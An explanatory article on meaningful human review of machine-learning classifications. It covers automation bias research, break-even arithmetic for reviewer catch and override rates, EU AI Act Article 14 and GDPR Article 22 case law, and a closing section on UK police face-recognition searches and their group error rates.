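# Meaningful human review of machine-learning classifications: what to require of a system from the design phase

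## Classifiers, reviewers and the errors each can make

In human review of machine-learning classifications, a person checks the output of a model that sorts people, images or events into classes. A hospital may use such a model to find head scans that show bleeding, and a welfare office may use one to choose which claims to investigate. The model, or classifier, learns from past examples and makes mistakes. The reviewer's job is to catch them. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk.

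Adding a human reviewer achieves little by itself. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer reduces risk only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change a result, and does so when the result is wrong. An organisation can grant that authority in a job description, but it can only tell whether reviewers use it by counting the mistakes they correct and those they leave uncorrected.

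### From case to score to class

During training, a program adjusts a classifier's internal weights until its outputs closely match the known answers for a large set of past cases. The classifier uses those weights to combine the measurable features of a new case, such as pixel brightness or income and payment history, into a number called the score. For head scans, the score might run from 0 to 1 and represent how likely a scan is to show a bleed. The hospital or its supplier chooses a threshold, and the system flags every scan that scores above it.

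Some healthy scans score high and some bleeds score low, so the classifier makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a case the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is one it wrongly passes. Moving the threshold reduces one kind but increases the other. Suppose 1,000 scans arrive and 100 of them show a bleed. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags 90 of the bleeds and also 90 of the 900 healthy scans, which makes 90 false positives, 10 false negatives and an accuracy of 90%. At 0.8, it flags 70 bleeds and 18 healthy scans. False positives fall to 18 and accuracy rises to 95.2%, but few doctors would call this an improvement, because the system now misses 30 bleeds instead of 10.

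Error rates can also differ between groups. A group that rarely appears in the training examples, or whose features the camera or records capture less well, tends to get less reliable scores, so using a single threshold for everyone produces more mistakes for that group. Such a difference in error rates or outcomes is called a group disparity, and it is what people usually mean when they call a classifier's decisions biased. Overall accuracy can hide a group disparity. If a classifier gets 90% of scans right for both men and women, but its errors are mostly false alarms for men and missed bleeds for women, the women are much worse off even though accuracy is the same for both groups.

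### Where a person can step in

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, summarises a talk in which Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden listed the ways people take part in automated decisions. A person may approve an output before anyone acts on it, monitor the running system with the power to intervene, or examine an output after someone has contested it, and these forms of review can catch different errors.

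Approval before action has the obvious advantage of timing. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, treats oversight in real time as potentially the most consequential kind, since the operator can still act before the output takes effect. But an approver can correct only what arrives on the desk. If the hospital sends its radiologists the flagged scans alone, then at the 0.8 threshold 18 of the 48 mistakes are in their pile and 30 are in scans that nobody opens. A perfect reviewer would correct 37.5% of the errors. At the 0.5 threshold, with 90 of the 100 mistakes among the flags, the same reviewer could correct 90%. (Deferral, a rule by which the system decides some cases itself and refers others to a person, raises the same question of who sees what.)

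Monitoring can cover every output or a sample, and can include analysis of many cases together. Detecting disparities between groups requires many cases, because a reviewer can't tell from one wrongly flagged scan whether the system wrongly flags one group twice as often as another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a real-time layer of oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from a systemic layer, where people study results gathered over days or weeks and can have the model retrained. It places the monitoring of fairness between groups in the systemic layer.

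Review on appeal starts with the affected person, who may bring facts that neither the classifier nor the first reviewer had. It depends on that person knowing that a machine was involved, and the EDPS points out that people often may not know this. Appeals also catch some errors far more often than others. A claimant wrongly accused of fraud has a reason to appeal, but people do not appeal decisions that wrongly favour them, and a patient whose bleed was missed does not know there is anything to contest.

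### Automation bias and the opposite failure

The best-known weakness of reviewers is automation bias, a term from aviation research. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how automating parts of flying affects people's judgement. In *Automation Bias*, an experiment with pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, they and their colleagues used the term for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", for example when a pilot follows a prompt and stops reading the instruments.

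People who rely on a machine's output can make two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a reviewer confirms a classifier's false positive. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a reviewer overlooks a false negative.

Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. The experiment, described in *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, put 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the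 aid could fail and that the other instruments never did. The aid stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although accurate instruments were on the same screen, and 23.1% of them followed all six.

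The aided students thought the aid was about 81% reliable, when it was really 94%, yet they still made errors by following it. They performed better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without the aid. But they also made a kind of mistake that people working alone hardly made.

Automation bias affects professionals working in their own field as well as students using a joystick. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. Automation bias is different from group disparity, which is also called bias. A reviewer who approves every output does so for all groups, and so leaves any disparity in the classifier unchanged.

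Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this under-reliance, as opposed to over-reliance, which is accepting bad advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023) also calls it "disuse". The same reviewer may do both. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, observe that people often cannot judge whether a recommendation is correct, so they follow wrong ones and override right ones. A log of final decisions is a poor guide to how often either error occurs. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, when a person's initial judgement and the machine's advice coincide, nobody can infer whether the person relied on the machine, and without a record of the initial judgement, nobody knows when the two coincided.

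### When review improves accuracy

Some arithmetic shows how good reviewers have to be. Let a be the classifier's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Let f be the wrongful override rate, the share of its correct outputs that reviewers overturn, and c the catch rate, the share of its wrong outputs that they correct. In a task with two classes, overturning a wrong output always yields the right one, so after review

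final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

The first term counts the correct outputs that reviewers leave unchanged, and the second counts the wrong outputs that they fix. Compared with the classifier alone, review gains (1 − a)c and loses af, so it helps only if (1 − a)c > af, or equivalently if c/f > a/(1 − a).

When a is 0.9, the catch rate must be more than 9 times the wrongful override rate. When a is 0.99, it must be more than 99 times. At 0.99, reviewers who overturn 1% of the classifier's correct outputs must catch 99% of its errors to break even, and if they overturn 2%, no catch rate is high enough. The required ratio rises with accuracy because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly overturn.

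People who review an AI system's verdicts can be much less accurate than the system alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI system that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. Participants who saw only its verdict followed it in 67.8% of the cases where it was right and overrode it in 43.8% of the cases where it was wrong. That implies an accuracy of 0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438, or 61.8%, about 13 percentage points below the AI alone. Because they overrode so many correct verdicts, they would have had to override about 97% of the wrong ones to match the AI's accuracy.

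Other participants in the experiment saw separate AI verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications, each with an explanation. They were more accurate (66.9%) but had a lower catch rate (35.4%). They agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy because it was usually right. An employer who tracked only accuracy would have recorded an improvement even though the safeguard had weakened. These were lay people judging car prices, and trained staff may well do better. Still, Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

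If every correct prompt that a student in Skitka's study failed to carry out counts as a wrongful override, the reported averages give an aid accuracy (a) of 0.88, a wrongful override rate (f) of about 0.056 and a catch rate (c) of 0.47. The students were therefore just above the break-even catch rate of 0.41, and their overall accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 88% for always following the aid.

How often reviewers agree with the machine is a bad substitute for c and f. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and people who follow it two times in three. Final accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong outputs, and 33.3% if they override only correct ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends reporting people's responses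 to correct and to incorrect outputs separately.

The accuracy a should be measured on the cases reviewers actually see. At the 0.8 threshold, the hospital's classifier is 95.2% accurate over all scans, but only 70 of its 88 flags are right. Radiologists who check flags therefore need a catch rate c about 3.9 times their wrongful override rate f, not the 20 times implied by the overall accuracy. At 0.5, half of the 180 flags are wrong, so c only has to exceed f. A lower threshold thus gives reviewers more flags to check but reduces the ratio of c to f they need.

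The same formula shows how review changes a difference in accuracy between groups. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.95 for group A and 0.85 for group B, and reviewers wrongly override 2% of correct outputs in each group.

| Catch rate | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.950 | 0.850 | 10 points |
| 0.5 in both groups | 0.956 | 0.908 | 4.8 points |
| 0.1 in both groups | 0.936 | 0.848 | 8.8 points |
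| 0.5 in A, 0.1 in B | 0.956 | 0.848 | 10.8 points |

Reviewers who catch half of the errors help both groups, but they help group B far more because it has most of the errors. Reviewers who catch a tenth of the errors leave both groups worse off than no review would, yet the gap still narrows from 10 points to 8.8. When c and f are the same for both groups, review multiplies the gap by (1 − f − c), so any overriding shrinks it, even random overriding. A smaller disparity is therefore weak evidence that review works. In the last row, reviewers perform well on group A and poorly on group B, and review widens the gap. A designer who wants review to reduce disparity has to measure catch rates and wrongful override rates separately for each group.

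### Ability and willingness to object

A reviewer with a low catch rate may be unable to tell wrong outputs from right ones, or may have doubts but not report them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, distinguish these cases using signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors. Response bias is the person's tendency to report an error, given the evidence they perceive.

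In the theory, each output gives the reviewer an impression, weak or strong, that something is wrong. Wrong outputs produce stronger impressions on average, but the bell-shaped distributions of impression strength for correct and wrong outputs overlap. The reviewer objects when the impression passes a personal cut-off, called the criterion, which works much like a classifier's threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in standard deviations. It is calculated from the two observed rates as d′ = z(c) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve.

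*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates the difference with a memory test for faces. One participant recognises 84% of the faces seen before and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% and wrongly claims to know 50%. The first scores 84% correct and the second 74%, but both have a d′ of about 2. The second is more willing to say yes. The same pairs of numbers can describe people who review a classifier with an accuracy of 0.9. The last row adds the better reviewer from the group example.

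| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | d′ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects readily | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 0.548 |
| Balanced | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.840 |
| Objects seldom | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.05 | 0.932 |

All three reviewers are about equally good at spotting errors, but only the one who rarely objects improves on the classifier. The poor reviewer in the group example, with a catch rate of 0.1, has a d′ of 0.77. Encouraging that person to object more often would spoil more correct outputs than it would fix wrong ones. Better information, more skill or more time might help.

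Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but they are seldom equally harmful. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for the best criterion, which is that a reviewer should object when the evidence is at least β times as probable for a wrong output as for a correct one. β is the ratio of correct to wrong outputs, multiplied by what is at stake in leaving a correct output alone and divided by what is at stake in catching a wrong one. With equal stakes and a classifier that is right 90% of the time, β is 9. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a wrongful override, β drops to 0.9. With that weighting, all three reviewers in the table do better than no review, and the balanced one does best. A designer therefore has to decide how harmful each kind of mistake is before telling reviewers how readily to object.

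The display can unintentionally shift a reviewer's criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. However, participants who received the AI's recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than participants without any AI. Those who got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation showed no significant shift. Knowing more about the task improved people's sensitivity but did not change their criterion. If the task were to identify suspects, accepting weaker evidence would lead to more false accusations.

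Whether a scan shows a bleed is a matter of fact, but Langer and colleagues stress that detection of unfairness can't be scored without first choosing a standard of fairness. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, set one in advance. Their participants learned a rule for which employees deserved a pay raise, then reviewed a company panel's decisions, each shown with the employee's portrait, name and scores, and flagged those that might be biased. The decisions came from people rather than a classifier, but the participants were doing a reviewer's job. Their willingness to object changed when a case matched common expectations about gender discrimination, such as a woman being denied a raise. The harm in a decision also had a large effect on willingness but only a small one on sensitivity. Such reviewers would have different catch rates and wrongful override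 rates for men and women, even if they could spot errors equally well for both.

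## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the legal tests for a meaningful review

In the EU, the main legal requirements for human review are in Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a safety function in a product that EU safety law regulates or, with some exceptions, if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes education, credit scoring and asylum. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

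Neither providers nor deployers have to comply with the oversight rules yet. The EU postponed the compliance dates through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act. According to the law firm Garrigues, the Council adopted it on 29 June 2026 and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the original compliance date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), the postponement covers providers and deployers alike, though both must already support the AI literacy of their staff. The Omnibus seems not to have changed the oversight rules themselves. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026,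 marks no amendment.

### Article 14 as a list of design requirements

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and develop the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider therefore has to plan for human review before the system is finished. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the intended use and under foreseeable misuse. For a classifier, these risks include discrimination as well as ordinary mistakes. Foreseeable misuse arguably includes a reviewer approving everything to get through the queue.

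Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It must settle these measures before the system goes on the market. For example, it might build a screen that hides the classifier's output until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, and tell the deployer how many cases one person can review in an hour. If that limit is in the instructions for use, Article 26 requires the deployer to follow it.

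Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act does not prescribe features, so the right-hand column contains examples only.

| What overseers must be able to do | A feature that would help |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Error rates by group and type of case, with running totals over many decisions |
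| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Test cases with known answers among the real ones, with feedback |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The score beside the threshold, and how often flags at that score have proved right |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | An override that takes no more steps than an approval, and a record of every action that an output triggered |
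| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop control that moves pending cases to a manual queue |

Ability (a) matters most for detecting disparities between groups, which a reviewer cannot see by looking at one case at a time. Ability (d) takes more work than it seems to, because reversing an output means finding the payment the office stopped or the letter it sent. Overriding an output before anyone acts on it may need only a button.

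Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer rejects 60% of false matches and 5% of true ones. If they judge independently, a false match gets past both 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the catch rate rises from 60% to 84%. The wrongful override rate also rises, from 5% to 9.75%, because either reviewer can block a true match. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and copies it, neither rate changes, so most of the benefit depends on the requirement that they verify separately. The real gain will be smaller even when reviewers work apart, because the same blurred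 picture can mislead both.

The two-person check has a wide exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The list does not mention time, but support would hardly be adequate if reviewers had only ten seconds for each case.

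Article 6(3) exempts classifiers in Annex III areas from all these duties if they pose no significant risk. One ground for exemption covers a system that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority checks the provider's claim beforehand, and that automation bias can turn a system that merely supports a decision into one that steers it. However, a system that profiles people cannot use the exemption.

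### The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) is, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires that reviewers can "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, a limit on wrongful overrides or a test that reviewers must pass. A provider could put a warning on the login page and argue that it had complied, even if reviewers then approved nine in ten wrong outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty merely to notify reviewers of the bias. An earlier European Parliament opinion was more specific. It referred to experiments and warned that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in every case, but the final recitals do not include this explanation.

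Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty should not fall on the provider alone. Psychologists link automation bias to the design of the interface, which the provider controls, but also to workload, tiredness, training, accountability and the social environment, most of which the deployer controls. Article 14 addresses the provider because the Act follows EU product-safety law, where the maker carries the main duties. Yet the bias occurs when the deployer's staff use the system, and Article 26(2) does not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the two articles together, so that the "competence", "training" and "support" in Article 26(2) include whatever the deployer can do about automation bias. This reading is sensible, but a court need not adopt it.

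Article 14 names automation bias but not people's tendency to reject good advice, so a provider worried about compliance could design an interface that casts doubt on every output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred human autonomy even if it leads to some human error. With a very accurate classifier, even rare wrongful overrides can outweigh all the errors that reviewers catch. Those overrides would harm the deployer and the people classified.

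Enforcing the duty is harder still, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the authorities should look at results, since paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective, and that signs of automation bias could serve as evidence of a breach. But a single wrong approval proves little, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Showing a tendency takes many decisions, and recreating the workplace as an experiment afterwards would probably cost too much. There is also no ready-made test to give the reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier point to the long dispute over whether the Implicit Association Test, a well-known measure of unconscious prejudice, predicts behaviour. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers were taught about automation bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Providers can make that evidence available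 by building in detailed logging.

Even a full log cannot establish whether a result is correct if people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier take a hiring example from Langer and colleagues. A provider states that its system will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The system then invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men. This gives the reviewer numerical evidence of unfairness, but one more invitation to a woman would bring the ratio to 100%, and the deployer may still judge the process fair. The provider's figure does not bind the reviewer either, because EU non-discrimination law determines what counts as discrimination, and courts applying it have so far relied more on context and intuition than on statistics.

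### The draft standard

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament briefing, they missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026, one standard on quality management had appeared, and the others were still in development.

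Human oversight has moved from the draft standard prEN 18229-1 to a draft of its own, prEN 18229-3. In December 2025, AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisory agency, still described prEN 18229-1 as a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went to national members for comment, Part 1 was titled only "Logging". The German standards body published prEN 18229-3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

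The new draft appears to go beyond the Act in places. The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on awareness of automation bias, "Testing for automation bias" and overload. It lists disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. For remote biometric identification, it has clauses on technically preventing the release of unreviewed identifications and on keeping reviewers independent of each other. However, the two clauses on automation bias together take up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed test method.

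Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard to refer to the current state of research, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with it. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement empirically might be best, but doubt that standard-setters will demand anything so expensive for every high-risk system. A checklist of causes and remedies, vetted by psychologists, would be cheaper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise says that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address effective oversight. A provider that follows a weak standard still gains the presumption of compliance, even if its reviewers catch very little. Outsiders also have trouble following the drafting of the standards. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in the process, according to the European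 Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### When a decision counts as solely automated

Data-protection law already applies, and its test is whether a person took any real part in the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

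An organisation that adds a human reviewer to the process may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives it a reason to appoint a reviewer who has no effect on the decision. Europe's data-protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under these guidelines, a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision, and they should consider all the relevant data.

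In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving such a score. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. Without the Court's ruling, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender would have to explain a score it did not understand, while the agency that did understand it would not have to explain it.

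Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that complying with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act does not take a system outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Even if a reviewer is well trained, aware of automation bias and free to decide, the decision may still be automated if the score determines it in practice.

A court cannot tell from the number of overrides alone whether human review of an accurate classifier is meaningful. If the classifier is right 99% of the time, a good reviewer will agree with it nearly always, and so will a reviewer who never opens the file. The organisation could supply better evidence by recording each reviewer's own judgement before showing them the output, and by measuring how reviewers respond to outputs it knows to be wrong.

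In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software reported signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and the court looked at what those reviewers had done. It considered their part little more than symbolic because Uber had not shown that they had a real influence on the outcome, and nobody had discussed the findings with the drivers first.

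In a separate case in August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority, which has also issued guidance on human intervention, fined Uber €824,990,000. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a complaint that a French human-rights association made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and plans to appeal. A spokesperson told Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that Uber's policies include human review, so the appeal may depend on how substantial that review was.

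The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone who applies the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. They allow most automated decisions but set tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, quotes the regulator's description of the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British company therefore has less reason than an EU one to appoint a reviewer, whether nominal or real, because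 it can admit that the decision is automated.

The regulator, the ICO, has yet to settle what "meaningful" requires in practice. It put draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), out for consultation on 31 March, and in mid-November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. A summary for employers from the legal publisher Chambers reduces the test to two points: the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority to change it. On that test, a review after a complaint comes too late to make the original decision a human one. The impact assessment accompanying the draft guidance, ICO (2026), found evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

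### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz and colleagues' four conditions are easier to use in the design phase than the courts' tests, and comparing the conditions with Article 14 shows where the article's requirements are weak.

Article 14 provides well for *causal power*, the power to change the outcome, through the abilities to override, reverse and stop. Abilities (a) and (c) cover much of *epistemic access*, or knowledge of the situation, but a reviewer who sees only the data the classifier used cannot discover that those data are wrong. The welfare officer therefore also needs the claimant's file and perhaps their phone number.

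Fatigue, haste and automation bias all weaken a reviewer's *self-control*, and the only remedy in Article 14 is awareness. The article does not cover *fitting intentions*, the reviewer's wish to reduce the risk. A caseworker whose manager counts closed cases has a reason to approve whatever arrives, however good the interface is. A designer can't choose the manager's targets, but can use the instructions for use to warn against judging reviewers by speed or by how often they agree with the machine.

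The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper on oversight builds on similar conditions. Its recommendations for meeting them include training in the system's limits, interfaces that help the operator understand an output, and working arrangements that give staff the time and real authority to disagree.

Such measures make good review possible but do not guarantee it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator could check the aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

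### Green's objection and the replies to it

Ben Green thinks that oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them depend on people judging when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests they do badly. The promise of oversight then makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system that is too inaccurate or unfair to run alone. When the system fails, the caseworker tends to get the blame, rather than the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

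Green would place the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. Without that evidence, it would have to test the oversight first. The justification would then go to public, democratic review, which could reject the system.

His claim about human ability is too broad if it means that review never helps. A reviewer who misses half of a good classifier's errors can still improve the results if they rarely overturn its correct outputs. Whether real reviewers manage that depends on the task, the staff and the design, so there is good reason to demand evidence before relying on them.

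Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, published *Human Oversight Done Right* in 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft. He wanted Article 14 to acknowledge that people often struggle to judge an algorithm's recommendations. He also called for empirical tests of human oversight in every high-risk application, and for feedback to reviewers on their past decisions. The final Article 14 requires no such test. If it did, the break-even ratio of catch rate to wrongful override rate could serve as a minimum pass mark where all errors are equally harmful. A pass would apply only to conditions like those tested, so a deployer that later doubled the caseload would need a new test.

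Walter's proposal answers Green's worry about unproven reviewers but not the other half of his demand, which concerns whether an agency should build the system at all. Reviewers might catch nearly every departure from a system's rules even if those rules are unjust, and measuring their catch rate would not show that the agency should not have built the system.

Human review can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. The GDPR grants a right to human intervention whether or not the intervention improves the average decision. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish correcting errors from other jobs a person in the process may do, such as justifying a decision or protecting the dignity of those it affects. On this view, someone refused a loan deserves a hearing from a person who can consider their circumstances and give reasons,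 even if the model is right more often.

Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), is sceptical of such a right. Human decision-makers have biases too, and often cannot explain their decisions, so he suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might protect people better. Any errors that reviewers add will also affect people who cared more about getting a correct decision than about talking to a person.

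The argument from rights is convincing for review at the affected person's request, by someone who listens to new facts, gives reasons and can change the result. It cannot justify listing that reviewer as a safeguard in the provider's risk assessment, because that is a claim about how often the reviewer catches errors, which must be supported by measurements. It also cannot justify a nominal reviewer. The drivers in the Amsterdam case had no hearing before they lost their accounts, and the accuracy of Uber's fraud software could not have made up for that.

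## British police searches of custody photographs by face recognition

British police search a national collection of custody photographs with software that, at some settings, wrongly suggests Black and Asian people as matches far more often than white people. The Home Office responds that trained staff check every suggestion before anyone acts on it. EU law, which requires two people to check a remote identification, does not bind these forces, so the protection depends on training, guidance and what officers do in practice.

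### From a CCTV still to a suspect

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of someone the police want to identify. It may come from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. An operator uploads it to the Police National Database, which holds records from all 43 forces in England and Wales and several other agencies. The software compares the face with about 19 million custody photographs and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then returns the highest-scoring photographs as a ranked list of candidates. The list depends on two settings, the maximum number of candidates and the face-match threshold.

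The operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the software's test results, an operator who confirms a match passes it to an investigating officer, who reviews the image again and considers the other evidence. Officers must treat the match as intelligence (a lead to follow up) and look for corroboration before acting on it.

Forces ran 252,798 searches in 2024, according to the parliamentary research office POST. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that the police inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match. A search can return candidates even when the wanted person is not in the database, so the 74% is not a success rate.

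### What the National Physical Laboratory measured

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the main measurements of the software, which is made by the German company Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned the evaluation from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18. The photographs included custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera pictures, and selfies. The test database held about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

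In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the person in the probe image. With no threshold, the software ranked that photograph first in 3,510 of them. Another 3,914 searches had no true match in the database. The false positive identification rate is the share of such searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold, so a search that returns 20 wrong faces counts only once.

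| Threshold | True matches found | False positive rate, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The laboratory compared groups at a threshold of 0.8 because the differences at that setting were large enough to test. The rates were 0.04% for white, 4.0% for Asian and 5.5% for Black subjects. Within the Black group, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

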